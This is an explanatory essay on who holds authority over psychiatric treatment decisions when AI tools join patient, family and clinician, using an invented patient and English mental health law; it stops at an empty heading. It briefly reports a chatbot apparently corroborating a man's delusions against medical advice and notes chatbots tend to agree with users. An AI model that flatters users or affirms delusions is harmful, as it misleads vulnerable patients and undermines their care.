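# Who decides when an AI system joins the patient, the family and the clinician in psychiatric care

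## The patient, the family and the clinician before any AI is involved

Treatment for a lasting or recurring psychiatric illness usually rests on a care agreement, an understanding between the patient, the clinician and often a relative or partner. Together they decide what the treatment is for, what it consists of and who does each task, such as prescribing, collecting the tablets or ringing the clinic when the patient stops sleeping. People seldom write the agreement down, and much of it goes unsaid until someone wants to change it.

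Some programs now estimate how likely a psychiatric patient is to relapse, and others suggest a drug or renew a prescription. This raises the question of who makes the final decision, meaning the one that commits the patient to a course of treatment and for which someone is accountable. A widely held view is that an AI may inform the patient, the family and the clinician but may not replace any of them. Whether that view is right depends partly on what the three already do for one another, and their roles are less clear-cut than the term "three parties" suggests.

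### An invented case

Beth, an invented patient, is 27 and lives in England with her mother. Some years ago she had a psychotic episode, in which she heard voices and held frightening beliefs that nobody could argue her out of. She recovered on an antipsychotic, a drug that reduces such symptoms, and has been well for two years. She still takes it every day to lower her risk of relapse. Psychiatrists call this maintenance treatment.

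Beth wants to stop taking her tablets. She has put on weight, feels slowed down, and would like to find out whether she still needs them. Her mother remembers the episode better than Beth does and dreads another. The psychiatrist is unsure. The drug probably protects Beth, but nobody can tell her whether she would have stayed well without it.

*Bridging the Gap Between Efficacy and Practice* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on severe mental illness, calls decisions of this kind preference-sensitive. One treatment is rarely best for everybody, and someone has to choose between more protection against relapse and fewer side effects. More evidence would help Beth and her psychiatrist, but they could not learn from it how much a calmer year is worth to her.

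### What each of the three brings and owes

A party to the care agreement is someone who can accept duties under it, give or withhold consent, and answer for what they do. Beth, her psychiatrist and her mother can all do these things, though very unequally.

Beth knows what the drug feels like and what she would risk to stop taking it. Her main obligation is to be honest about what she takes, because the psychiatrist relies on her reports to plan treatment. Nobody can penalise her for missing a tablet, but if she hides it, the psychiatrist's next judgement will be based on false information.

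The psychiatrist contributes knowledge of the illness and the drugs, experience with other patients, and the legal power to prescribe. The psychiatrist's duties are the heaviest and the easiest to enforce: a careful assessment, an honest account of the options (including no drug at all), confidentiality, and continued care if Beth chooses against advice. A court or a professional regulator can hold a doctor accountable for neglecting them. Doctors' own preferences also affect their advice. In an Australian experiment that Dong and colleagues describe, 52 doctors and 49 patients chose between hypothetical treatments. The doctors accepted a higher risk of side effects for a stronger effect on symptoms, while the patients gave more weight to whether they could tolerate the drug. Beth's psychiatrist may lean towards maintenance for the same reason, without noticing that this is a preference.

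Family here means the relatives, partners and friends who give regular unpaid support, whether or not the law gives them a say. Schuster, Holzhüter and colleagues (2021), in *'Triadic' shared decision making in mental health*, describe how such people monitor medication and help with money, housing and social contact where services fall short. Beth's mother would probably be the first to notice a relapse. She took on her duties by choice and can give them up, for example by no longer reminding Beth about her tablets or even by no longer sharing the house with her. That gives her real leverage, but she can consent only to her own part in the agreement, not to her daughter's treatment.

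### Capacity, consent and refusal

Beth's authority to decide for herself depends on her decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh information about a particular decision and to communicate a choice. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has capacity, and an unwise choice alone does not show that they lack it. Capacity can vary between decisions and over time. A patient may be able to decide about a tablet but not about selling a house, or may lose capacity in an acute episode and regain it a month later. Beth can explain what happened to her last time, what the drug does and what might follow if she stops, so she has capacity for this decision, however rash it looks to her mother.

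Consent is agreement by a person who has capacity, has the relevant information and is free of undue pressure. Beth has been consenting each time she swallows a tablet, mostly without thinking about it. A patient with capacity can also refuse, and need not give a good reason. Beth would withdraw her consent by stopping the tablets. If she carries on only because her mother has threatened to throw her out of the house, it is doubtful whether she is consenting.

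In shared decision making, the clinician and patient, and sometimes the family, exchange evidence and preferences and choose a treatment together. *Level of shared decision making and associated factors*, a study of patients in north-west Ethiopia, includes in its definition a conversation about each side's responsibilities. Defined this way, shared decision making is one way to make the care agreement, or to revise it when somebody wants a change.

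A common form of the procedure, the three-talk model of Glyn Elwyn and colleagues, begins with "team talk", in which clinician and patient establish that there is a decision to make and that they will make it together. They then compare the options in "option talk" and choose in light of the patient's preferences in "decision talk", going back a step when needed. The model includes only these two people, but Johannes Hamann and Stephan Heres, two psychiatrists who worked on the German study by Schuster and colleagues, proposed using team talk to settle who else should join and in what role. For Beth, that would mean saying whether she wants her mother in the room and, if so, whether her mother is there to provide information, support Beth or argue for the tablets.

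A surrogate is a person with legal authority to decide for a patient who lacks capacity. In England a patient can appoint one in advance by signing a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, or the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy. Beth's mother is neither an attorney nor a deputy, and even if she were, she could not decide for Beth while Beth has capacity.

An advance directive is a statement that a person makes, while they have capacity, about the treatment they would want or refuse if they later lost it. Beth could write now that in another episode she would accept her current drug, refuse one that made her ill before, and want her mother told at once. Under English law, a valid refusal that applies to the treatment in question generally binds clinicians just as a refusal made at the time would, except where mental health law allows compulsory treatment. Clinicians can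 take a request for a particular drug into account but do not have to follow it.

### Where the family stands in law

The mother of an adult patient usually provides information and support but does not make treatment decisions. Beth can have treatment without her mother's agreement and end it despite her mother's objection. In some legal systems, the next of kin become surrogates by default when a patient loses capacity. Many families expect this, but it is not the case in England. If the patient has no attorney or deputy, the clinician must act in her best interests and, where practicable, consult the people who care for her. Beth's mother would then be entitled to have her opinion heard, but she would not make the decision.

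Confidentiality further limits the family's role. Unless Beth agrees, the psychiatrist may not ordinarily tell her mother what dose she takes or that she has asked to stop, though a serious risk of harm can justify disclosure. The psychiatrist may still listen to her mother. If she rings the clinic to report that Beth has been awake for three nights, the psychiatrist can take the call without confirming anything in return. Practice often falls short of this. Dong and colleagues cite British research in which strict hospital privacy rules, poor communication and dominant doctors left families with little part in the decision.

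As a rule, relatives do not decide for the patient, but there are exceptions. When a child is too young to make the decision, someone with parental responsibility usually consents. A relative who has been appointed as a surrogate can also decide. A third exception arises in the law on detention in hospital, where England is moving from one system to another.

Under the Mental Health Act 1983, every detained patient has a "nearest relative", whom the professionals identify from a statutory list. The patient has no say in who it is. For Beth it would almost certainly be her mother, because they live together. The nearest relative can block an admission for treatment by objecting to it, and the professionals then have to ask a court to displace the relative. The nearest relative can also order the patient's discharge, unless the clinician in charge reports that the patient would be likely to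 act dangerously.

The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, replaces this figure with a "nominated person", whom patients can choose themselves. The nominated person must be at least 16 if the patient is 16 or over, and at least 18 if the patient is younger, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's guide, *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act*. If an approved mental health professional (a specially trained practitioner, usually a social worker, who applies for detentions) has to choose the nominated person for a child, people with parental responsibility take priority, according to the minister's account of an amendment in *Consideration of Lords message* (2025), Parallel Parliament's copy of the Commons debate.

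The nominated person has considerable powers but does not make the final decision. The professional must consult the nominated person before applying to admit a patient for treatment, unless that is impracticable or would cause unreasonable delay. If the nominated person objects, the application can go ahead only with a report certifying that the patient, if not admitted, would be likely to act in a manner dangerous to herself or others. If the professional overrides the objection, the nominated person can take the case to a tribunal. The new Act therefore gives the patient more choice of spokesman but makes the spokesman's objection easier to override, because this will require only a professional's certificate, whereas it now requires a court.

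None of this applies in practice yet, and the June 2026 version of the official text marks the sections on the nominated person as not in force. A first group of sections, mostly on prisoners and on patients whom a court or tribunal has discharged under conditions, took effect on 18 February 2026. Regulations in April added two more, on private care providers and the reporting of incidents, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026). In the summer, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, a page that tracks the reform, gave no time-frame for the other changes. The delay is deliberate, because the UK government's *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper* put a new code of practice and staff training first, with the pace depending on staff and money. NHS Providers, which represents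 health service trusts, expects the first significant reforms in 2028 and the whole programme to take about a decade. Until then, the 1983 Act governs practitioners' work, according to Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*. Beth's mother therefore remains a potential nearest relative, and would have that role only if someone sought to detain her daughter.

### How compulsory treatment moves authority away from the patient

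Compulsory treatment is the main exception to the patient's right to refuse. Under the 1983 Act, a hospital may detain someone for treatment on an application supported by two doctors if the disorder and the risk meet the statutory criteria. These criteria do not include lack of capacity, and the hospital can give a detained patient medication for her illness against her will even if she fully understands it. If she still refuses after three months, the hospital must obtain a certificate from an independent doctor. Until then, the "responsible clinician", the professional in charge of the case, has authority over treatment. The patient can challenge the detention before a tribunal. Her nearest relative can also contest the detention but cannot choose the drug.

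A community treatment order extends part of this authority to patients who have left hospital after detention. The responsible clinician sets conditions and can recall the patient. These conditions can include where the patient lives, attending appointments and abstaining from alcohol, according to a speaker in the committee debate on the reform (Parallel Parliament, *Mental Health Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate*, 2025).

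The *Mental Health Act 2025* will raise the threshold for detention when the relevant sections come into force. Professionals will have to show that serious harm may result without treatment, and to consider the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm. The first period of detention for treatment will fall from six months to three. The Act also requires a written care and treatment plan for patients in England who are detained or under a community order, so the care agreement is written out most fully for the patients who are least free to reject it. When preparing the plan, the clinician must consult the nominated person, any attorney or deputy and anyone else who cares for the patient, if that is practicable and appropriate.

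Beth is well, and wanting to stop a drug is no ground for detaining anyone. But if she stopped and became severely ill, the same powers could apply to her, and a doctor could then give her the drug she had refused while well. All three of them know this, and it affects their conversation even before anyone mentions it.

### How often the three meet

Schuster and colleagues tried to find out who takes part in practice, not just who may do so by law. Between October 2018 and August 2019 they recruited patients in German psychiatric hospitals, excluding wards for old-age psychiatry and for alcohol and drug dependence. On each ward they asked clinicians for the next two or three patients due for discharge, and they interviewed 247 patients and the clinicians treating them. They also tried to reach the person each patient named as caregiver and succeeded in 94 cases, which gave the study 94 triads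 of patient, caregiver and clinician. About 62% of the patients had a mood disorder and 27% had schizophrenia or a delusional disorder. A third of the caregivers were parents, a quarter were partners, and 13 were not relatives. The interviewers asked open questions face to face, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories.

In the full group of 247, according to both patients and clinicians, the caregiver and the clinician in charge had been in contact in only about a third of cases. The other patients had nearly reached discharge without any contact between the two. The researchers did not observe conversations and counted any kind of contact, so a phone call about visiting hours could count as much as a joint decision about a drug. Decisions that all three made together must have been rarer still, but the study does not show how much rarer.

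Among the 94 triads, the three groups gave different accounts of what the family was for.

| Share of each group giving this answer | Patients | Family | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family member's role in the illness is to give support | 98.4% | 92.6% | 66.7% |
| "I tried to bring about contact between family and clinician" | 16.0% | 40.4% | 27.7% |
| There was a conflict between family and clinician | 1.1% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
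| Involving the family improves the therapy | 40.4% | 53.2% | 36.2% |
| The clinician should take the first step | 67.0% | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| The patient should decide whether contact takes place | 16.0% | 22.3% | 14.1% |

Views differed most on whether caregivers were harmful. Clinicians saw 36% of caregivers as playing a negative role, either by causing or sustaining the illness or by being ill themselves. Among clinicians, 27.7% saw no benefit in involving the family, compared with 17% of patients. Family members complained that clinicians were hard to reach and did not take them seriously.

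Those who had been in contact also disagreed about what had happened. The numbers are small because the questions went only to people who reported a contact (28 patients, 28 caregivers and 40 psychiatrists, according to Schuster and colleagues' charts). Caregivers most often described themselves as looking for information (46.4%) or as experts on the illness (42.9%). Psychiatrists seldom saw them as experts, and more often saw them as giving the patient a feeling of security (30%) or, in 17.5% of cases, as behaving inappropriately. Half the caregivers said they had mainly put forward their own opinion rather than the patient's. Beth's mother would fit this pattern because she has her own opinion about the tablets, and anyone who treats her as her daughter's messenger will misread what she says.

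Most people in every group wanted the clinician to take the initiative, but only about a quarter of clinicians had done so. That looks more like neglect than a principled objection to involving families. The evidence is limited, however, because the caregivers who agreed to an interview may have been closer to the patients than average, many answers were vague, and the views of inpatients near discharge may differ from those of outpatients who have been well for two years. Still, smaller studies suggest the same pattern. *Experiencing (Shared) Decision Making*, based on 15 telephone interviews, found that patients and relatives strongly wished to take part in decisions but often could not. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, note widespread reports that services leave patients out of decisions about their own treatment, even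 where professionals accept the principle of involving them.

In East Asia, families tend to be central to treatment decisions. Dong and colleagues report that Chinese mental health professionals often described relatives, rather than patients, as making these decisions. Family support was associated with better adherence (taking medication as prescribed) and higher self-esteem, but relatives could also override what the patient wanted. In a Malaysian survey of people with schizophrenia, 56% preferred to decide for themselves, and only 35% reported a high degree of shared decision making.

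### Whether sharing the decision helps

Dong and colleagues gathered 42 studies from 2014 to 2024, with 8,798 participants. Only four were randomised trials in their own right, the design that can best show whether sharing a decision causes a better outcome. In all four, some aspect of the decision itself improved in the short term, but no effect lasted.

The trial closest to Beth's situation was also the smallest, with 17 people who had a first episode of psychosis. Some of them used a decision aid about antipsychotic medication, which lays out the options and helps patients work out what matters to them. They scored 12.6 on a scale of decisional conflict, which measures how torn and uninformed people feel about a choice, against 28.8 in the comparison group, and their consultations took no meaningfully longer. With only 17 participants, the result is no more than encouraging. A German trial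 with 264 inpatients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder compared usual care with training patients to take a more active part in consultations. The trained patients did become more active, but six to twelve months later they were no more likely than the others to be taking their medication as prescribed. In a British trial with 694 patients, training staff made no significant difference after six months to how far patients felt that services supported their autonomy. A Japanese trial of training for clinicians, with 124 patients, found early gains in engagement and a drop in decisional conflict, but the drop did not last.

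Dong and colleagues therefore rate the evidence for short-term benefits of such training as moderate and for lasting ones as low. Large surveys link shared decisions with better adherence and satisfaction, but patients who get on well with their doctors may simply be more likely to report all three. An earlier Cochrane review of mental health conditions in general, by Aoki, Yaju, Utsumi and colleagues (2022), reached similar conclusions. According to a summary on the website POCN, patients may feel more involved in the short term, long-term effects are uncertain, and the evidence on clinical outcomes is weak.

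Nobody can promise Beth that a well-run conversation will keep her out of hospital. The case for holding one rests mainly on her right to take part in a decision about her own body and life, and on the modest but fairly consistent finding that people feel less torn about their decision afterwards. But a psychiatrist could also steer the decision while Beth believes she is making it herself. In one German interview study that Dong and colleagues cite, psychiatrists held back their recommendation until late in the consultation because patients tended to choose the option they had heard last.

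### The kinds of AI at issue

Five kinds of AI could enter Beth's case. Relapse prediction software estimates how likely she is to fall ill again within a given period, using health records or data such as her sleep and phone use. Treatment selection software ranks drugs or doses by how well they are likely to work for a patient like her. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, can advise a psychiatrist who types in the details of the case. Beth or her mother can consult a chatbot at home, with or without telling the clinic. Automated renewal software reissues existing prescriptions, and the most independent versions do so without a clinician reviewing each request.

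## How an AI tool changes the relationship among the three

A tool can affect a decision without having a standing among the people who make it. Any of these five tools could affect whether Beth keeps taking her tablets. Her bathroom scales could too, if she finally makes up her mind because of a number she sees one morning, but nobody would consider the scales a party to the care agreement.

### Instrument, adviser or party

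An AI tool might be an instrument that one person reads, an adviser whose opinion Beth, her mother and the psychiatrist all weigh, or a full party to the care agreement. An instrument's output favours no course of action until somebody interprets it. An adviser's output is already an opinion about what is wrong or what to do, and each of the three can accept or reject it. A full party must be able to take on duties, give consent and be held accountable, as the three people can.

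A blood test that measures the level of Beth's drug is an instrument. A low reading might mean she has missed tablets or her body breaks the drug down quickly, and the psychiatrist has to find out which. A colleague who sees Beth once and recommends a lower dose is an adviser. The colleague owes Beth honesty and care, and could become a party by taking over her treatment. Until then, Beth and her psychiatrist are free to ignore the recommendation.

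Relapse prediction software can be an instrument or an adviser, depending on how a clinic sets it up. If it adds a risk score to the other measurements on the psychiatrist's screen, it is an instrument. If it uses the same calculation to send Beth, her family and her psychiatrist a message that she is showing signs of relapse and should see somebody this week, it is an adviser. A chatbot is an adviser from its first reply because it produces recommendations, reasons and answers to objections, though often only one of the three sees the conversation. Neither program meets the test for a party, because neither can have obligations to Beth or be held accountable for failing her.

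An AI tool can have a great deal of influence on a decision without being a party to it. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* points out that a system with no moral or legal agency can still change what patient and clinician see and how much authority they attach to a recommendation. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, draw on their research into advance care planning and peer support to argue that people may treat a system as an authority even if nobody has given it that role, especially if it writes fluently and with apparent feeling. For example, Beth's psychiatrist could truthfully call a program "only an adviser" and still find that nobody in the room wants to contradict it.

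### The AI as a "third" in care

Writers on medical AI often describe it as a third presence beside the doctor and the patient. Triberti, Durosini and Pravettoni (2020), in *A "Third Wheel" Effect in Health Decision Making Involving Artificial Entities*, warned that AI might, among other things, delay or paralyse decisions that the doctor and patient were trying to make together.

*The Artificial Third*, a viewpoint article by Haber, Levkovich and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to psychotherapy. Psychoanalysts have long described a "third" that shapes what happens between therapist and patient, such as the father in Freud's account of childhood, or the "analytic third" that Ogden thought the two create between them. Haber and colleagues argue that a language model differs from these concepts because therapist and patient can talk with it as well as about it. In a thought experiment,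 they imagine a program that listens to a live session, picks out patterns in the patient's story, suggests interventions to the therapist and writes a summary afterwards. They also fear that people will credit it with too much expertise, and that the judgment of experienced therapists will count for less.

Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, also treats AI as a third party but wants it to remain subordinate to the clinician's judgment, with doctor and patient making the final decision. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, adopts her triad of doctor, patient and AI, and adds that the AI is invisible. A psychiatrist can introduce a trainee who is sitting in, and the patient can object. Software that transcribes the conversation or scores the patient's risk runs out of sight, and a patient who suspects it is there may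 hold back what matters most. Morgado proposes making disclosure of the software part of informed consent. Beth would then know the software was in use, but not how it had reached its score. Morgado calls the article a selective perspective, so it is better read as an argument than as a survey of the evidence.

*The ménage à trois of healthcare* (2024), a review by forensic medicine specialists at the University of Verona, is mainly about consent. It covers medicine in general and proposes seven principles. At each step of care, patients would learn what the AI does, how independently it works and what would happen if they refused it. They could then accept it at one step and refuse it at the next. Beth might let a program check her tablets for interactions but not let it estimate her risk of relapse.

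The review's first principle requires patients to understand how the AI works, but according to its conclusion, consent cannot extend to the AI's inner workings. The review also describes an alliance between physician, patient and AI, yet its principles give the AI no duty and no right to refuse, and leave all the explaining, accompanying and protecting to people. By the test above, the "third actor" is at most an adviser.

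An AI tool can also change the roles of doctor and patient. *An ethical assessment of professional opinions on concerns, chances, and limitations* reports interviews with professionals about AI for older patients. They described one arrangement in which the AI is the expert and the doctor only advises the patient about it, and another in which doctor and software are equals and the patient is little more than a source of data.

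### Counting the family

Haber and colleagues, Giacobello, Morgado and the Verona review all describe a clinician and a patient, with the AI tool as the third participant. Beth's care already involves three people, so adding the tool raises the number of pairs from three to six, including one between the tool and Beth's mother.

The link between the software and Beth's mother matters because it can give her mother information without going through the psychiatrist, who is bound by confidentiality. If her mother suspects a relapse and the program flags one too, together these can outweigh Beth's own account. Beth can also use a chatbot's answers to support her side in a disagreement with her mother and the psychiatrist. A phone that monitors Beth's speech for changes may pick up her mother's voice, and Beth cannot consent to that on her mother's behalf. But her mother can also correct the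 software in a way few clinicians could, since she knows that Beth always sleeps late on Sundays.

### From Beth's phone to an alert

Suppose that Beth and her psychiatrist agree to lower her dose in steps over several months while a relapse predictor runs on her phone. Beth supplies most of the data. She answers short questions about her mood, sleep and voices (active symptom monitoring), and the phone automatically records her movements and location (passive sensing). She can choose her answers but has less control over what the sensors record unless she leaves the phone at home. *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* reports that people with psychosis feared being judged by clinicians for their movements and routines and feeling pressure to change them.

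The software turns the data into an estimate of risk, and somebody has to decide how high the estimate must be to trigger an alert. That person may work for the company or the health service and may never meet Beth. *A Relational Framework* therefore treats the consultation as part of an organisation, whose purchasing, settings and training affect what the clinician sees. A psychiatrist with neither the time nor the information to examine an alert cannot meaningfully oversee it.

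How much each recipient sees also matters. A psychiatrist who can see that Beth slept badly for three nights can ask her why, but a mother who receives only a red warning wouldn't know to ask about sleep.

Finally, somebody must be able to correct the result. Beth may know that she slept badly because the neighbours had a party, but her explanation will do little good unless she can record it and a named person is responsible for removing the false alert from her notes. Otherwise, another psychiatrist may read the alert two years later and take it as fact.

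### Who hears first

In the sixth week of the reduction, Beth sleeps badly and stays indoors for three days, which triggers an alert. She may be relapsing or have a cold.

If the alert goes only to Beth's mother, she learns something that the psychiatrist would ordinarily have needed Beth's permission to tell her. She can bring it up over breakfast, press for the old dose, or ring the clinic with more than a hunch to report. Beth then has to dispute the alert as well as her mother's opinion, in a house where she depends on her mother's goodwill. The alert also burdens her mother, who must decide late at night whether to do anything and is likely to blame herself if she waits and Beth becomes ill.

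An alert that goes only to the psychiatrist gives more power to the person who already has the most. The psychiatrist can ring Beth the same day, which may be what she needs, but also controls her prescription and could support an application to detain her. Beth may pick up the phone with no idea why the clinic is calling. Her mother could have explained about the cold, but nobody has asked her. The alerts also place a burden on staff. *Mental Health Professionals' Perspectives on Digital Remote Monitoring* describes interviews with 59 professionals, who saw value in early warnings but worried about their workload and about who would be responsible.

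If Beth alone receives the alert, she can rest, ring the clinic herself or keep quiet. Several months without an alert would also support her case for the next reduction. But people who are relapsing do not always realise it, so Beth may dismiss a correct warning.

The three could also agree on the order in which the tool alerts them. It might alert Beth first, the clinic only if she has not replied within a day, and her mother only in circumstances Beth has chosen. Agreeing on this while Beth is well would not remove the differences in power, but it would let her negotiate before anyone has an alert to use against her.

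### What 58 people with psychosis said about alerts

The fullest evidence on these choices comes from *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, by Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026). Between November 2022 and November 2023, they interviewed 58 people in contact with mental health services in Manchester, Glasgow, Edinburgh, London, Sussex and Wales. The average age was 39, and a third belonged to an ethnic minority. The interviewers explained in plain language how a program might learn to predict relapse from symptom questionnaires and phone sensors, and asked participants what they thought of it. Interviews typically lasted about 43 minutes. Working with people who had experienced psychosis, the researchers grouped the answers into four themes: accuracy, human oversight, trust and choice, and benefits.

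Participants were mostly willing to tolerate early mistakes, but they expected the program to improve and wanted to know beforehand how often it would be wrong. False alarms worried them, and one mentioned the boy who cried wolf. A person told they are relapsing may become frightened enough to deteriorate, or may face unnecessary treatment. A missed relapse could give false reassurance and lose the chance to get help early. Several thought missed relapses were worse because they could discuss a false alarm with their team, though this works only if the team listens. One participant admitted that the computer might be right and they might be wrong. A small minority doubted that any such program could be accurate enough to trust. The systematic reviews that Eisner and colleagues cite have so far found only moderate accuracy.

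Nearly everyone thought that using such a system should be voluntary and that nobody should lose access to care for refusing it. They disagreed more about who should receive the alerts.

| Recipient | What participants hoped for | What they feared |
|---|---|---|
| The person with psychosis | A nudge to take care, useful to people who live alone or do not notice a decline | Panic, or worry that itself brings on a relapse |
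| The clinical team | A phone call, earlier help, and attention for those who need it most | Detention or a higher dose, or no response from overstretched staff |
| A relative or friend | Reassurance, a conversation, and someone who can explain unusual behaviour | Upset, interference, and alarm in relatives who live too far away to check |

Many participants were enthusiastic about receiving alerts directly, though some wanted a clinician or relative to see them first. More were willing than unwilling to share alerts with their clinical team, and those who trusted the team minded errors less. One participant who had been through detention and forced treatment feared that clinicians would use an alert against them. Another, who had found doctors too ready to believe second-hand reports, liked the idea of information that came straight from the patient. An alert could therefore weaken or strengthen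 a patient's position, depending on how clinicians had treated them before.

Participants insisted that relatives be involved only if the patient consented and the two had a good relationship. One participant recalled that their mother phoned the care team without calling them first, and staff arrived ready to detain the participant. The mother had misunderstood, and had to write to the hospital to say so before her child could leave. No software was involved in this case, but an automatic alert to a parent could make such calls more frequent, or could prevent some of them if it went to the patient at the same time.

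Eisner and colleagues suggest that patients might write an advance directive about what should happen after an alert. In England, much of it would count only as a request. Their findings are limited because participants were judging a system that did not yet exist, a few did not seem to understand how it would work, and people interested in the technology may have been more likely to volunteer. All the participants were patients, so the study's account of relatives reflects only patients' views.

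Relatives may want a tool that monitors the patient for them. In *Measuring Users' Receptivity Toward an Integral Intervention Model Based on mHealth Solutions*, a carer in Israel wished for a watch or similar device that would report when a son skipped his medication or saw his doctor. *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis*, the protocol for a trial of daily self-monitoring by phone, gave the patient control and included carers only if the patient had nominated them.

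### Chatbots that patients and relatives consult alone

A clinic can decide where a relapse alert goes, but it has no such control over a chatbot that Beth opens in her bedroom. The Verona review ends with the half-provocative question of whether doctors might one day be excluded from the new triangle. Some patients already have part of the conversation without their doctors.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The figure was 27.7% among those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician. Of all those who had asked a chatbot, 63.3% had told nobody. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, note that the survey did not ask specifically about telling a doctor, but they think it plausible that some users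 had an appointment where they could have mentioned it and did not. They also cite an American Psychological Association survey of 1,200 psychologists, of whom 77% had treated patients who used AI for mental health support and 30% had patients who had used it to diagnose themselves.

Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, analysed open-ended answers from 311 South Korean psychiatrists and trainees and concluded that AI sometimes acts as a "competing interpretive reference point" in consultations. In these cases, the patient arrives with an explanation of the illness, and the psychiatrist has to respond to it. This can help patients who find it hard to speak up, because they may come with clearer questions and a better understanding of the options. Haber and colleagues hope that AI will loosen the professionals' monopoly on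 expertise.

The danger is greatest when illness has affected the questions a patient asks. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The case shows that a clinician may have to counter advice a patient has received from a chatbot outside the appointment, although a single case cannot show that the chatbot made the man worse.

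*Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) illustrates a relative's use of AI only with a fictional example from kidney medicine, in which a parent asks a chatbot for low-salt meals and gets plans that suit neither the family's tastes nor its budget. In psychiatry, chatbots could be more divisive. Beth might ask how to come off an antipsychotic after two good years, while her mother asks how to persuade her daughter to keep taking the drug that keeps her well. Each question assumes an answer to what they disagree about, which is whether Beth still needs the drug. Chatbots tend to go along with their users, so both women may come to the appointment more confident and with better arguments.

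Kahlon and colleagues describe a proposal that clinicians should routinely ask about chatbot use, explore what the patient gets from it before raising concerns, and invite the patient to bring in the questions and answers. If Beth and her mother both did so, they and the clinician could together weigh the advice each had received privately. Beth would have to be free to say no, because her conversations may contain things she has told nobody else.

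### An AI as mediator

Chung, Xu and Pollack go further and propose a single AI that patient, caregiver and clinician would share. Their fictional patient, Alex, is 16 and has chronic kidney disease. His clinician wants to protect his kidneys, his parent wants him to keep to the diet, and Alex wants to eat with his friends. None of them mentions these aims at the clinic, the diet fails, and tension grows at home. The proposed system would help Alex log his meals and the situations he finds hard, and would give everyone the same summary before the appointment. It would also point out where their assumptions differ and show how his blood pressure might change depending on how strictly he followed the diet, but Alex, his parent and his clinician would still make the decisions.

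A shared summary might bring together Beth's weight gain and sluggishness, her mother's memories of the last episode and the psychiatrist's doubts about the drug. That could be valuable, because clinicians and families seldom met in the German hospitals that Schuster and colleagues studied. But Alex's case is easier in one respect. He is a minor, and his parent has a recognised part in the decision, whereas Beth is an adult and can keep her mother out of the decision. A summary that everyone can read might disclose what Beth has told only her psychiatrist. Her mother might also not admit to being exhausted if she knew that Beth would read the summary.

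Neutrality is even harder for an AI mediator to achieve, because the clinic would probably choose and configure it. A graph of Beth's projected relapse risk with and without tablets would also quantify what her mother fears, while feeling slowed down is difficult to plot. Sim and Choo found that in peer support, AI suggestions could ease a supporter's mental load, but overly directive ones risked shifting responsibility away from the supporter. A mediator that moved from laying out a disagreement to proposing a dose would run the same risk.

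*Rethinking Health Agents*, a conceptual paper, leaves open whether such a system would calm family tensions or inflame them. The related evidence is small and also comes from kidney care. In *Understanding Perspectives of Patients, Caregivers and Clinicians towards Emerging Collaborative-decision Making Technologies*, Chung, Ortega and colleagues (2026) showed mock-ups of three tools, including an AI voice assistant for clinic visits, to six young patients, six caregivers and seven clinicians from one American children's hospital. Caregivers were the most open to all three. Some patients and clinicians distrusted the AI, and one patient feared that it would mix up their information with someone else's. If families in psychiatry reacted the same way, Beth's mother would be the most likely to welcome a mediator, and Beth, whose treatment is at stake, might need persuading.

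## Stopping, maintaining or changing treatment with an AI prediction in hand

Suppose the relapse predictor on Beth's phone estimates a 20% chance that she will relapse in the next year if she keeps taking her antipsychotic. Beth, her mother and the psychiatrist have all seen the figure, and none of them disputes it. Beth could stop the drug, stay on it, lower the dose or switch to a different one.

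### Whose agreement each decision needs

Beth can stop treatment on her own, because she has capacity and does not meet the criteria for compulsory treatment. *Early Dose Reduction or Discontinuation vs Maintenance Antipsychotics After First Psychotic Episode* (Sommer, de Beer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 70% of people on antipsychotics stopped taking them within a year, and adds that people often stop without a clinician's supervision. In *Healthcare Professionals' perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health* (Auf, Nygren and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish health professional says, "I can't force anyone to make changes, and neither can any AI." Beth's psychiatrist can still advise against stopping, offer a gradual reduction instead of a sudden halt, and arrange to see her more often.

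Treatment continues only if the psychiatrist keeps prescribing and Beth keeps taking the tablets. Beth can stop taking them, and the psychiatrist can decline to renew a drug that has come to do more harm than good. Maintaining treatment seldom looks like a decision because it carries on until somebody objects, and a repeat prescription can easily continue after the reasons for it have gone. According to Sommer and colleagues, guidelines recommend one to two years of medication after a first psychotic episode. Beth has been well for two years, so her next renewal warrants a proper discussion, even if she ends up staying on the drug.

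Beth can switch to a different treatment only if she and the psychiatrist agree on it. Her consent to her current tablets does not extend to a different drug, and the psychiatrist need not prescribe one just because Beth has read about it. If they cannot agree, Beth can stop taking her current drug or stay on it for as long as the psychiatrist is willing to prescribe it.

None of these decisions needs her mother's agreement, but her mother can help with each. If Beth stops the drug, her mother can describe what the first signs looked like last time and say what she is and isn't prepared to do if they return. If Beth stays on it, her mother can see whether she takes it. She also sees Beth asleep at noon, so she can usefully report side effects even though she wants the treatment to continue. If they consider a change, she may remember which earlier drug made Beth ill.

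### What a relapse forecast supplies

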